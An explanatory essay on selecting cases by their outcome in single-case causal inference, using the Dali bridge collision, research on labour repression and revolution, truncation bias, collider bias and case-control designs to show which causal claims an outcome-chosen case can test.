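# Selecting on the dependent variable in single-case causal inference

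## Causes, mechanisms and cases chosen for their outcome

Selecting on the dependent variable means choosing cases because of their outcome (the dependent variable), which is what the researcher wants to explain. Social science methods courses warn against it because such a sample can mislead researchers about how strongly a cause and an outcome are associated. Yet historians of revolutions, accident investigators and engineers who examine a failed AI system all start from something that has already happened, often from a single instance. They then attempt single-case causal inference, which means using evidence from that one case to work out what caused the outcome.

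The investigation of a shipping accident in Baltimore is an ordinary example of the practice. On 26 March 2024 the containership Dali lost power on its way out of port and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed and six highway workers died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, announced its explanation in November 2025. *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts* (NTSB, 2025) reports that the label banding on a single wire had kept the wire from going fully into its terminal block. The connection was inadequate, a breaker opened, two blackouts followed, and the ship lost propulsion and steering close to the bridge. The NTSB investigated this voyage because of how it ended, rather than selecting it at random from a list of voyages.

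On a strict reading, the textbook rule against selecting on the dependent variable implies that an investigation of a single accident, such as the Dali's collision with a bridge, cannot teach us anything about causes. King, Keohane and Verba (1994) write in *Designing Social Inquiry* that when researchers select observations for one value of the outcome, "nothing whatsoever can be learned about the causes of the dependent variable" unless they also take account of instances with other values. They criticize scholars who explain the outbreak of war by studying only wars, and voter turnout by interviewing only nonvoters. The same objection applies to the Dali investigation. If badly seated wires are just as common on ships that don't hit anything as on ships that hit bridges, then loose wires do little to explain why ships hit bridges, and inspecting the Dali's switchboard cannot show how common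 they are on other ships.

### The terms, on one example

Whether the objection defeats the investigators' causal claim depends on what kind of claim it is, and describing the claim requires a few terms. A *case* is "an instance of a class of events", in a definition from George and Bennett (2005) that John Gerring quotes. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, adds that a case has boundaries in time and space. The Dali's last passage down the Patapsco River is a case, but the investigator has to decide what it is a case of: a blackout on a ship, a ship striking a bridge, or a bridge giving way under a blow. That decision determines the *outcome*, Y. Here the outcome is the ship's contact with the bridge, so Y = 1 if contact occurs and Y = 0 if it does not. The *suspected cause*, X, is the badly seated wire.

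A *singular causal claim* is a claim that X caused Y in one particular case. The NTSB's official finding on the Dali makes two such claims, attributing the contact to a loss of electrical power and the loss of power to a loose signal wire with improperly installed banding. Investigators also make smaller singular claims in reaching such a finding. One of them, Todd Gianelloni, told the board that the first low-voltage blackout happened because "wire one" lost its electrical connection to terminal block 381 (Acharya 2025, in *NTSB*). An *average effect* is the amount by which X changes the chance or level of Y across a population, such as how many more bridge strikes there would be per million voyages if every ship had such a wire than if none did. The finding on the Dali includes no estimate of that effect.

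The *mechanism* is the chain of steps by which X produces Y. Methodologists define the word in several incompatible ways, and Wang, after reviewing the definitions, keeps only what they share, a chain of causes that ends in the outcome. Some researchers name just a single link in the middle (X → M → Y), which for the Dali might be "electrical failure". Derek Beach and Rasmus Pedersen, whose textbook Wang discusses at length, want every part described as an entity doing something. On the ship, the banding holds the wire short of its clamp, the wire loses contact, the breaker opens, the lights and pumps lose power, and the rudder stops responding. The longer version is harder to write but easier to check, since the investigator can look for evidence of each part.

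Within the case, the investigator looks for a *trace*, a piece of evidence that ought to exist if the mechanism operated. The NTSB's forensic team took a month to find the wire, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* (2025), and a photograph shows crimp marks at the far end of its tip, a sign of a tenuous connection. Brady, Collier and Seawright (2006), in *Toward a Pluralistic Vision of Methodology*, call such evidence a causal-process observation. They contrast it with an observation in ordinary statistics, which is a whole row in a table. Each row might record a ship's age, its length, whether it had a loose wire and whether it hit anything. That table has no column for the crimp marks, which are evidence of how this particular wire sat in its clamp.

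*Process tracing* tests a mechanism with evidence of this sort. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses, and teaches it with a Sherlock Holmes story in which the suspects are the hypotheses and the clues are the evidence. Process tracing needs at least one *rival*, which is another mechanism that could have produced the same outcome in the case. A hypothetical rival here is that contaminated fuel stalled the generators. Contaminated fuel and a loose wire would both leave a dark ship and a broken bridge, so the outcome cannot distinguish between them. Fuel samples could, and so could a record of whether the breaker or the generators failed first.

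A rival explanation is easy to confuse with an additional cause. Ali, Sweeney and Deliso (2025), in *Cargo ship initially lost power due to loose wire*, report that the NTSB also found problems in the Dali's machinery and electrical systems, which prevented a full recovery after the first blackout. These problems do not compete with the loose wire as an explanation. The loose wire and the failed recovery may both have been necessary for the ship to hit the bridge, in which case both were causes.

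### What would have happened otherwise

Most singular causal claims rest on the idea of *counterfactual dependence*. Wang pairs the claim that C caused E with the statement that if C had not occurred, E would not have occurred. In the Dali case, the statement is that if the wire had sat properly in its clamp, the ship would have passed the bridge.

King and colleagues turn the idea into a subtraction. Their example is a congressional election in New York's Fourth District in which a sitting Democrat runs again. Imagine going back to the start of the campaign and changing one thing, so that the incumbent stands down and the party nominates somebody else. The difference between the Democratic vote in the real election and the vote in the imagined one is the causal effect of incumbency in that district. The same can be done for the ship. Write Y(1) for the outcome with the loose wire and Y(0)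 for the outcome on the same night with a sound one:

effect of the wire in this case = Y(1) − Y(0)

Y(1) is known to be 1 because the ship hit the bridge. If Y(0) = 0, the effect is 1, meaning the wire caused the collision. If Y(0) = 1, perhaps because some other fault would have blacked the ship out at the same spot, the effect is 0.

The comparison is only as good as the choice of what to hold constant in the imagined version. King and colleagues hold everything constant up to the moment of the change, but let whatever follows from the change vary. An incumbent's name recognition comes partly from being an incumbent, so holding it constant would remove part of the effect under study. For the Dali, the crew, cargo, current and course should stay the same, but the loss of steering should not be held constant, because a loose wire would cause damage by disabling the steering.

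Researchers cannot observe Y(0), the outcome without the cause, in a case where the cause was present. The Dali's first electrical failure came at 1:25 a.m., according to WorkBoat's *NTSB*, and nobody can observe what would have happened on the ship at that moment if the loose wire had been fully inserted. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986, and King and colleagues insist that no research design removes it, however much data or experimental control the researcher has. An experiment on a thousand ships could estimate the average effect of loose wires by comparing ships that have them with ships that do not, but it would not show any one ship in both conditions.

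The problem is harder for a researcher who has only one case. Records can show that each step in a chain took place, but it is much less clear how they can show that one step caused the next, because that depends on what would have happened without the first. Wang takes an example from the philosopher Rosa Runhardt, who criticised Kristin Bakke's study of the Second Chechen War. Bakke had shown that foreign insurgents arrived, that schools and training camps followed, and that radical tactics such as suicide bombing came after those. Runhardt objected that Bakke had offered no evidence of what the Chechen fighters would have done if the foreigners had stayed away, and so had documented a sequence without showing that its links were causal.

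### Two questions about causes

"How much does X raise the chance of Y?" and "Did X produce Y here, and by what steps?" sound similar, and people confuse them without noticing. John Stuart Mill distinguished them in the nineteenth century. Bennett and Elman (2006), in *Qualitative Research*, use the modern labels. Studying the *effects of causes* means asking what a factor contributes on average in a population, while studying the *causes of effects* means explaining how an outcome came about in one or a few cases.

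A cause can have a tiny average effect and still have made the difference in most cases where both it and the outcome occurred. As an invented example, suppose that one voyage in a million ends in a bridge strike when a ship's wiring is sound, and three in a million when it has a loose wire like the Dali's. The average effect is then two strikes per million voyages. Provided a loose wire never prevents a strike, about two of the three strikes in a million voyages with loose wires would not have happened with sound wiring. The average does not identify which two, so anyone who wants to know whether the Dali's strike is among them has to examine the Dali itself.

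Proving what caused one accident also doesn't show how much that cause raises the risk of accidents in general. An investigator could prove that the loose wire caused the Dali accident and still not know whether loose wires add two bridge strikes per million voyages or two hundred. WorkBoat reports that investigators believe the badly seated wire was installed when the ship was built, a decade before the accident. If they are right, the ship sailed for years with that wire before it struck the bridge.

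Researchers also disagree about which research aims matter more. King and colleagues put estimating causal effects ahead of identifying mechanisms. Bennett and Elman, who speak for the case-study tradition, reply that explaining particular outcomes is a legitimate aim in itself and has its own rules. They attribute much of the dispute over case selection to this disagreement about aims.

### How the dispute arose

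The dispute began in research on nuclear strategy and international crises. Rational deterrence theory holds, roughly, that a state will not attack if it expects attacking to leave it worse off than the status quo. In the 1970s and 1980s, several scholars compared historical crises in detail and concluded that the theory had failed. In *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, Achen and Snidal (1989) replied that these tests violated standard principles of inference and were "so biased as to be useless". They considered case studies essential for building theories but unfit for testing them.

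Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, brought the criticism into comparative politics, which compares countries' domestic politics. Geddes remarked that graduate students all learn not to select on the dependent variable, but few remember why. To remind them, Geddes tested arguments from several influential studies on more representative samples, including the argument that repressing labour leads to fast economic growth. King, Keohane and Verba then included the prohibition in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), a general manual for qualitative research. Their version was less absolute than its best-known sentence suggests. They credited the sociologist Theda Skocpol with partly solving the problem in a book on revolutions by adding brief accounts of countries that had crises but no revolution. They also allowed in a footnote that a study without any variation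 in its outcome could be useful as part of a larger research programme. Bennett and Elman describe generations of applicants for academic posts whose job talks risked coming to a halt when someone in the audience asked about the prohibition. The manual is still in use, and its new edition has a new preface by Keohane and King.

Case-study methodologists took about a decade to settle on an answer. In a 1995 symposium on the book, Ronald Rogowski pointed out that some of the most influential work in comparative politics had broken the rule and still produced valuable findings. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, agreed more with the critics. They understood *selection bias* as systematic error caused by how cases enter a study, whether through the researcher's choice or some process in the world, and they accepted that small comparisons of extreme cases are open to it. They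 also thought that many accusations of bias were really disagreements about what a study was trying to explain, but they firmly agreed with the critics that evidence from inside a case could not overcome the bias.

Collier later changed position on that point. By 2004 Collier and several co-authors held that process tracing avoids the bias because it does not work by comparing cases, and Bennett and Elman endorsed this view two years later. The political scientist Phillips Shively objected that analysis within a case is just as vulnerable to the bias, because cases with extreme outcomes have often reached them for unusual reasons. Brady and colleagues replied that a researcher may identify those reasons correctly and goes wrong only in assuming that they hold for other cases.

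## How choosing cases by outcome distorts a comparison

Critics of choosing cases by outcome may have either of two errors in mind. One is to treat a trait that all the chosen cases share as a cause, without checking whether cases with a different outcome have it too. The other is to conclude that a factor makes little difference in general because it makes little difference among the chosen cases. Collier and Mahoney call the first the "no-variance" problem and reserve the term "selection bias" for the second. King and colleagues call both selection bias, which in Collier and Mahoney's view drew attention away from the second error, the one econometricians had studied.

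### A trait that all the cases share

Geddes found the error of treating a shared trait as a cause in research on fast-growing economies. Scholars asking why some poor countries had industrialised so quickly tended to study Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control of workers and unions during the years of fastest growth, and several scholars concluded that this control had helped. They gave plausible reasons, for instance that quiet unions attract foreign investors. But they could not tell from these five countries whether governments in slow-growing economies controlled labour just as tightly.

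Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression, using the US State Department's human rights reports. A country scored 1 if unions were free, chose their own leaders and went on strike reasonably often, as in India and Jamaica. It scored 4 if unions were illegal or wholly under government control, if strikes never happened, or if violence against workers was very severe, as in Syria and in Chile after the 1973 coup. South Korea and Brazil scored 3. Geddes then compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982, leaving out communist countries, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars.

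The results depend heavily on which countries are compared. Geddes measures the relationship between repression and growth with r-squared, the share of the variation in growth that a straight line based on repression accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Among the five favourite countries, repression was fairly high everywhere and was unrelated to which grew faster. Among seven East Asian countries, r-squared was .56, a strong relationship. Across the developing world it was .07, and the line sloped slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Among countries at least as advanced as South Korea, it was .01.

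Regional specialists choose countries they know and may not consider growth rates, but they can still come close to selecting on the outcome. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year in this period, compared with 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa, so choosing East Asia was close to choosing high growth.

Geddes did not claim to have refuted the labour argument. The test had only two variables, and a third might have hidden a real relationship. A straight line would also miss the relationship if moderate repression helped growth but extreme repression harmed it.

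Geddes also re-examined *States and Social Revolutions*, Theda Skocpol's book on France, Russia and China. In Skocpol's account, a foreign military threat pushes state officials into reforms. A landowning class with its own wealth and a share of political power blocks the reforms, the old regime breaks up, and peasants in self-governing villages rebel. Skocpol checked the later steps against countries that had no revolution, such as Prussia and Japan, where the upper class was too dependent on the state to block reform. Geddes saw no such check on the first step, the foreign threat. Many countries with similar landowning classes and villages may have faced foreign threats without having a revolution.

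Several Latin American countries seemed to have the kinds of classes and villages that the theory required. Geddes counted a country as threatened if it had lost a war and had also been invaded or lost territory. She allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow. Seven such defeats led to no revolution. Two revolutions, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, happened without such a defeat. Only Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952, fitted the theory.

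Seven exceptions would refute a claim that threats always bring revolution when the other conditions are present. Jasjeet Sekhon replied in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) that the same data fit a probabilistic claim, that a threat makes revolution more likely but not certain. One in eight of the defeats led to revolution. Geddes lists the periods with neither a defeat nor a revolution only as "all others", without a number, but a rough count is possible. Nine countries with about 160 years of independence each make 72 twenty-year periods, of which about 64 had no defeat. Two of those 64 had revolutions, or about 3 percent, compared with 12.5 percent after a defeat. The difference favours Skocpol, but it depends entirely on Bolivia.

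Collier and Mahoney object to the test for another reason. Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and had explicitly excluded the Mexican and Bolivian revolutions. None of Geddes's countries meets that description, so the theory could fail in all of them and still be right about France. But the restriction also removes Bolivia, the only case in the table that supported Skocpol.

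### How truncation flattens a slope

A researcher can have plenty of variation in the outcome and still go wrong by cutting some of it off. *Truncation* means leaving out every case above or below some value of Y. Collier and Mahoney illustrate it with a hypothetical scatterplot of regional governments. X is how "civic" a region is, an idea they borrow from Robert Putnam's study of Italy, and Y is how well its government performs. The best-fitting straight line through all the points is

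Y = 15.5 + 0.77X

so each extra point of civicness goes with about three-quarters of a point of performance. Now suppose that a researcher who is interested in good government keeps only the regions that score 120 or more on performance. The slope of the line through those regions is 0.18. The regions themselves are the same as before, but civicness now seems to matter less than a quarter as much.

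The line flattens because selection is correlated with the *error term*, the part of each outcome that X does not account for, which appears on the plot as a point's vertical distance from the line. A region with a civicness of 60 has a predicted performance of about 62, so it enters the sample only if something else, such as a rich economy, lifts it at least 58 points above the line. A region with a civicness of 160 has a predicted performance of about 139, so it enters even if other factors put it 18 points below the line. The less civic regions in the sample therefore all perform far better than their civicness predicts, while many of the more civic ones perform no better than predicted. This makes X correlated with the error term within the sample, but ordinary regression assumes that the two are unrelated.

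Excluding cases with high outcomes can bias a comparison just as excluding cases with low ones can. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, imagine a researcher who estimates the effect of education on income from a sample of people earning less than $15,000. The sample leaves out well-educated people with high incomes, so the estimate is too low. A similar bias arises without a sharp cut-off whenever the outcome affects a case's chance of getting into the sample. Selection by people other than the researcher can also distort the results. Winship and Mare describe studies within colleges which found that scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, hardly predicted who would graduate. Those students had already passed through several stages of selection, as some test-takers never applied and colleges rejected others. When Charles Manski and David Wise modelled those stages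 together with graduation, they found that the score was a strong predictor.

Collier and Mahoney argue that badly run governments are relevant even to someone who cares only about well-run ones. Two governments in their plot, A and B, both score above 120, but B performs much better than A and its region is much more civic. Civicness explains little of the gap between them if we use the flattened line, but all of it if we use the original line, because A and B lie the same distance above that line. Studying bad governments therefore improves the explanation of good ones, provided that civicness works the same way in both.

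Choosing cases by X leaves the expected slope of the line unchanged, as long as the true relationship is straight. If a researcher keeps only the regions with civicness above 100, the sample still includes every region at each remaining level of civicness, whether its government is good or bad. The errors still average zero at each level, so the expected slope is still 0.77, although the estimate is less certain with fewer points. Winship and Mare require a straight relationship because a curve's slope varies, so the estimate would depend on which range of X the researcher kept. Keeping only one value of X brings back the no-variance problem, because the researcher has no other value to compare it with.

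King and colleagues think researchers can often accept truncation because they know the direction of the bias. In their example, each accounting course at business school adds about $10,000 to a graduate's starting salary. A student who looks only at graduates earning at least $100,000 estimates the gain at $5,000 per course. A student who knows about truncation can treat that estimate as a minimum, and the advice to take more accounting still holds.

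That reasoning is safest when there is a single explanatory variable. Winship and Mare warn that with several, the bias can go in either direction unless the variables follow particular distributions. King and colleagues mention another exception, which arises when effects differ from case to case. If poverty increases political violence more in countries with a recent history of violence than in other countries, a study of those countries alone will exaggerate poverty's average effect in Latin America.

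Geddes's East Asian result also doesn't fit the usual direction of the bias. Truncation should have weakened the link between repression and growth among fast-growing countries, but Geddes found a strong link there and almost none elsewhere. Collier and Mahoney therefore doubt that selection bias was responsible. They noticed that three of the seven East Asian countries seemed to be missing from the comparison of more advanced countries. They also thought that Chile, Argentina and Uruguay might belong in a different category, because powerful labour movements there had contributed to economic crises and years of low growth. They tentatively concluded that, with those changes, the wider comparison would also show a substantial positive correlation. Their criticism weakens Geddes's evidence against the labour argument, but it doesn't justify basing that argument on five successes. Collier and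 Mahoney agree that slow-growing countries had to be part of the comparison.

Even experts can mistake one of these problems for the other. In *The Competitive Advantage of Nations*, Michael Porter studied ten countries, all of them successful traders or rapidly becoming so. King and colleagues complained that the outcome hardly varied. Collier and Mahoney pointed out that Porter was explaining why particular industries succeed or fail, and had examples of both. They saw the problem as truncation. All ten countries were competitive overall, so Porter was likely to underestimate the effect of anything that makes a whole economy competitive. They suspected this had influenced his conclusion that each nation's problems and their best solutions are unique.

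### The same bias in a causal graph

Epidemiologists describe the problem with causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) argued in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* that a variety of biases in medical studies share one structure. In each, the researcher has *conditioned on* a common effect of two variables, which means looking only at cases where that effect has a certain value. One of the two variables is the exposure or a cause of it, and the other is the outcome or a cause of it. A common effect is also called a *collider*, because two arrows run into it.

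UC Davis' *Selection Bias* (2026), a set of notes on a textbook by Hernán and Robins, gives the example of folic acid in early pregnancy. Suppose that folic acid has no effect on heart malformations but makes miscarriage less likely, while malformations make miscarriage more likely. Live birth is then a common effect of folic acid and malformations. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 women use folic acid and 1,000 do not, and each group has 100 malformed fetuses. Without folic acid, 80 percent of the normal fetuses and 40 percent of the malformed ones survive to birth. With it, 90 percent and 70 percent survive. A researcher who studies only live births will find malformations in 40 of 760 babies without folic acid (5.3 percent) and in 70 of 880 with it (8.0 percent), so folic acid will wrongly appear to cause malformations. Randomly assigning the women to the two groups would not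 have prevented this, because the distortion arises after treatment.

The outcome Y is itself a common effect, since X influences it and so does everything else that matters to it:

X → Y ← other causes

Even if X and the other causes of Y are unrelated in the population, they are usually related among cases with a high Y, because a case that reached a high Y without much X probably had stronger other causes. This pattern flattened the line in the civicness example.

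Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010), in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling*, add a point to a graph of the variables to show whether a case enters the sample. If an arrow runs from the outcome to that point, looking only at sampled cases has the same effect as conditioning on the outcome. In one of their examples, listening to loud music and being male or female both affect hearing loss but are unrelated to each other. If researchers choose people partly by whether they have hearing loss, the two can become associated in the sample.

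Selection bias can occur without a collider. Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, imagine a government that uses a voluntary online survey to measure how free fitness centres affect people's heart health. Most respondents are well-off. They already exercise, or could afford to, so the centres help them less than they would help poorer people. The survey can therefore give the right effect for its respondents but greatly underestimate the effect for the country. Qiu and colleagues prove that a researcher can recover the population's average effect from a selected sample only if all populations that fit the researcher's assumptions and would produce that sample have the same average effect. Assumptions about the shape of the distributions can satisfy this condition because they allow the researcher to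 infer the missing part from the observed part. However, the proof assumes a continuous outcome, so it does not apply to records that describe the outcome only as "failed".

### When sampling on the outcome works

A *case-control study* also selects people by outcome. Researchers collect people who have a disease and a sample of people who do not (the controls), then compare how many in each group had been exposed to the suspected cause. Didelez and colleagues note that the design was controversial for a long time and is now among the most popular in epidemiology. It suits rare outcomes because a random sample would contain hardly any cases.

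Suppose 10,000 industrial sites use the same type of machine, 2,000 of the machines have some feature X, and 80 of the sites have had a failure.

| | Failed | Did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With X | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| Without X | 40 | 7,960 | 8,000 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Failures occurred at 2 percent of sites with X and 0.5 percent of sites without it. The *risk ratio* is the first risk divided by the second, or 4. The *odds* of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, so the *odds ratio* is (40/1,960) ÷ (40/7,960), or about 4.06. The two ratios are close because failures are rare.

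An investigator who looks only at the 80 failures learns that half of them had X, but can't tell whether X is linked to failure without knowing how common X is among all sites. In this example, a fifth of all sites have X, so finding it at half of the failures suggests a link. If half of all sites had X, the same figure would suggest no link, and if four-fifths had it, X would appear to protect against failure. Geddes accused the labour scholars of this mistake of looking only at cases that had the outcome they wanted to explain.

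Suppose the investigator now draws 80 controls at random from the 9,920 sites that did not fail. About 16 of them will have X and 64 will not. The odds of having X are then 40 to 40 among the failures and 16 to 64 among the controls, which gives an odds ratio of 4. Without rounding to whole sites it would be 4.06, the odds ratio for all 10,000 sites. Because the estimate uses only 160 sites, it is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 8.

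This works because comparing the odds of failure with and without X gives the same odds ratio as comparing the odds of X with and without failure. Sampling fewer non-failures shrinks both numbers in that column of the table by the same proportion, which cancels out. Didelez and colleagues explain that only the odds ratio, and measures calculated from it, are independent in this way of how common the outcome and the exposure are. The risk ratio changes with the number of non-failures sampled. In the sample of 160, 71 percent of the sites with X failed and 38 percent of those without it, so the resulting risk ratio of 1.9 is meaningless.

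*A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* (2023) gives the corresponding result for logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. If a person's chance of entering the sample depends only on whether they have the disease, the estimated effects of the other variables are unbiased and only the baseline is wrong. In the machine example, every failure entered the sample but only one in 124 non-failures did, so the estimated baseline odds of failure are 124 times too high.

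The controls have to enter the sample regardless of whether they have X. Suppose the investigator finds controls through maintenance records, and sites with X are twice as likely to keep such records. About 26 of the 80 controls will then have X instead of 16, and the odds ratio will drop to about 2. Entry into the sample now depends on both X and failure, which makes it a collider. *Uncovering Selection Bias in Case-Control Studies Using Bayesian Post-Stratification* (Geneletti, Best and colleagues, 2013) describes case-control studies as particularly prone to selection bias. It uses outside data to reweight two of them, one on electromagnetic fields and childhood leukaemia and one on mothers' exposure to hairspray at work and a birth defect in boys. The odds ratios were only moderately sensitive to the bias. Even without selection bias, an odds ratio measures an association, and if machines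 with X also tend to be older, their age may cause the failures.

Adding controls helps much less when an investigator has only one failure. If inspectors checked the wiring on 100 ships that had never hit a bridge and found a badly seated wire on two of them, they would know that the Dali's loose wire was unusual. But inspectors who look long enough will find something unusual on any ship, and an odds ratio based on this one accident would be infinite. To find out whether the wire caused the accident, they would have to examine the Dali itself.

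## Deciding which claims an outcome-chosen case can test

A case chosen for its outcome can test some claims but not others, so an investigator should write down the claim before looking for evidence.

Deciding which claims a case can test includes saying what its outcome is being contrasted with. Collier and Mahoney take the term *contrast space* from Alan Garfinkel's work on explanation, where it means the alternatives that make an outcome worth explaining. Someone may ask why the Dali hit the bridge instead of passing under it, or instead of running aground. The loose wire helps explain why the ship did not pass safely, but not why it hit a pier instead of running aground, because a ship without steering could do either.

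The table lists six kinds of claim. In each row the investigator has a single case and picked it because Y = 1.

| Claim | Example | Can the case test it? | What a test requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| X has a certain average effect | Loose wires add two bridge strikes per million voyages | No | Voyages with and without loose wires, including safe ones |
| A mechanism has a certain frequency | Loose wires cause a tenth of all bridge strikes | No | Many strikes, chosen without regard to their cause |
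| X is necessary for Y | No ship hits a bridge unless it has lost power | Yes, and one case without X refutes it | A strike by a ship that had power |
| X is sufficient for Y | Every ship that loses power near a bridge hits it | No | A ship that lost power near a bridge and missed |
| The mechanism operated here | The loose wire led to the Dali's collision | Yes | Traces that are more probable under this mechanism than under its rivals |
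| The mechanism can occur | A loose wire can lead to a bridge strike | Yes | One case in which it did |

### Averages and frequencies

To estimate the average effect of loose wires, a researcher needs the risk of a bridge strike both with a loose wire and without one. A collection of bridge strikes cannot provide either risk, because it leaves out every voyage that ended safely. King and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot learn about causal effects from such a collection. Collier, Brady and Seawright, in *Critiques, Responses, and Trade-Offs*, add the technical correction that a regression on these cases does produce an estimate of the effect, but it is always zero.

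To see why, suppose that the true relationship is

Y = a + bX + e

where b is the effect of one more unit of X and e is the error term. The researcher keeps only cases in which Y equals some fixed value C. In all of them,

e = C − a − bX

so a case with one more unit of X has an error term that is lower by exactly b. The regression cannot separate the two, and the estimated slope is b − b = 0, whether the true effect is large or small. This is the flattening of the civicness line taken to its limit.

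A researcher could estimate the share of bridge strikes caused by loose wires from cases that all have Y = 1, because that share concerns only strikes. If investigators examined 50 strikes, chosen without regard to their cause, and blamed loose wires for five, they would estimate the share at 10 percent. A single strike caused by a loose wire shows only that the share is above zero. Even complete records of every strike would not show how often a loose wire blacks out a ship in open water, where the crew restores power and no strike follows.

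Researchers can easily overlook this limit when they find an unfamiliar cause in an extreme case. Collier and Mahoney call such a discovery "complexification based on extreme cases" and regard it as a real contribution. Researchers go wrong when they apply the new explanation to the full range of cases.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

X is *necessary* for Y if Y never occurs without X. X is *sufficient* for Y if Y always occurs when X is present. Each claim forbids one combination:

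| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X present | Consistent with both claims | Refutes "X is sufficient" |
| X absent | Refutes "X is necessary" | Consistent with both claims |

A researcher who studies only cases with the outcome can test whether a cause is necessary, because a counterexample would be a case with the outcome but without the cause. Claims about necessary causes are common in social science. Collier and colleagues mention Gary Goertz's inventory of 150 of them, and cite Timothy Wickham-Crowley's hypothesis that no social revolution happens in Latin America unless the United States has withdrawn its support from the regime. A critic could refute this hypothesis by finding, among Latin American social revolutions, one against a regime that still had American support.

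Choosing cases by outcome does not undermine a test of whether a condition is necessary. If it is necessary, no case has the outcome without the condition, so no method of choosing cases can find one. Collier and colleagues argue that truncation distorts an average by overrepresenting unusual cases, whereas a claim of necessity is supposed to hold for those cases too. They also argue that a deterministic model has no error term, so selection cannot be correlated with one. That argument seems too strong for a condition that is only necessary, because other factors must still explain why the outcome follows in some cases where the condition is present and not in others.

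A counterexample refutes a claim only if it falls within the claim's scope. Geddes found revolutions in Mexico and Nicaragua that did not follow a military defeat. These cases would refute the claim that such a defeat is necessary for revolution anywhere, but not Skocpol's narrower theory about states that were never colonies. Researchers therefore need to define a claim's scope before they look at the case. Otherwise they can save any claim by declaring each counterexample outside its scope.

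Measurement errors also weaken a refutation. Suppose that 20 percent of all cases lack X and that investigators overlook X in 5 percent of the cases that have it. If X is necessary, they will report it missing in 5 percent of cases with the outcome. If X is irrelevant, they will report it missing in 24 percent, which is the 20 percent that lack it plus 5 percent of the remaining 80. A report that X is missing is therefore about five times as likely if X is irrelevant as it is if X is necessary. That is good evidence against the claim that X is necessary, but it is far from disproof. Bear Braumoeller and Goertz devised a statistical procedure for deciding when an apparent counterexample could be an error of this kind.

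A case chosen for its outcome is much harder to use to confirm a claim than to refute one. For example, every ship that has hit a bridge was afloat at the time, but we learn little from that about why ships hit bridges.

Methodologists disagree about whether cases without the outcome can also test necessity. Charles Ragin, Douglas Dion, and Braumoeller and Goertz regard cases with the outcome as the main test. Jason Seawright replies that any case could have had the outcome without the cause, so every case that did not is some evidence for the claim. Both positions are reasonable, but a case with the outcome can provide much more evidence than one drawn at random. Suppose that X is irrelevant, that a fifth of cases lack it, and that the outcome occurs in one case in a hundred. A case with the outcome then has a one in five chance of disproving the claim, compared with one in 500 for a case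 drawn at random. Seawright's approach is useful when a researcher runs out of cases with the outcome, as Skocpol did after three revolutions. It also provides data for estimating a weaker, probabilistic relationship if the claim fails. A researcher who can study only one case will learn more about necessity from one with the outcome.

George and Bennett write in *Phase One*, a chapter on designing case studies, that a single case can refute a claim that X is necessary or sufficient for Y. But a case chosen because Y occurred can refute only the claim of necessity, since a case that refutes sufficiency must have X and lack Y. For example, if the wire on the Dali was badly seated from the time the ship was built, then every earlier voyage that ended safely shows that such a wire is not sufficient for a collision.

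### What the outcome, the cause and a further trace are worth

To test whether the loose-wire mechanism operated on the Dali, let H1 be the hypothesis that the wire blacked out the ship. Let H2 be the invented rival from earlier, that contaminated fuel did so while the loose wire did no harm. According to both, the wire was loose (X) and the ship hit the bridge (Y). Let E be a further trace, such as a record showing that the breaker opened while the generators were still running normally. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly E favours one hypothesis over the other:

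P(E | H1, X, Y) / P(E | H2, X, Y)

The top line is the probability of finding E if the wire was the cause, and the bottom line is the probability of finding E if the fuel was the cause.

Critics of choosing cases by outcome may object that these probabilities describe bridge strikes in general, while the investigator has only a case that somebody selected. Let S stand for the selection of the case. By the rules of probability,

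P(E | H1, X, Y, S) = P(E | H1, X, Y) × P(S | E, H1, X, Y) / P(S | H1, X, Y)

If selection depends only on X and Y, the chance of selection is the same with or without E. The two selection terms then cancel, which leaves P(E | H1, X, Y). The same happens under H2. The likelihood ratio is therefore the same as for a case drawn at random from all those with the same X and Y.

Suppose 200 ships with loose wires hit bridges, and the wire was to blame on 100 of them and bad fuel on the other 100. The breaker opened first on 90 of the ships with a wire failure and on 10 of the ships with bad fuel, so this trace was nine times as common when the wire was to blame. If an agency investigates one strike in ten at random, it can expect to find the trace on nine ships of the first kind and one of the second, and the ratio is still 9. Leaving out safe voyages doesn't change the ratio, because it compares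 only ships that hit bridges. In the civicness example, by contrast, the researcher compared regions with different values of X, and truncation had kept a different mix of regions at each value.

The cancellation fails if the traces themselves affect which cases get studied, for instance because an agency publishes a report only when it has found an electrical fault.

If a researcher selects a case because a ship hit a bridge, the collision favours neither hypothesis, since the case would include a collision whichever mechanism was responsible. Accident reports and histories can obscure this when they present the disaster as the final and strongest confirmation of their account.

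Finding X can carry some weight if the investigator chose the case on Y alone, but often very little. Suppose that one hypothesis says X contributes to the outcome and implies that 90 percent of cases with the outcome have X. The other says X is irrelevant and that 80 percent of all cases have it, whatever their outcome. When the chosen case turns out to have X, the likelihood ratio is

0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125

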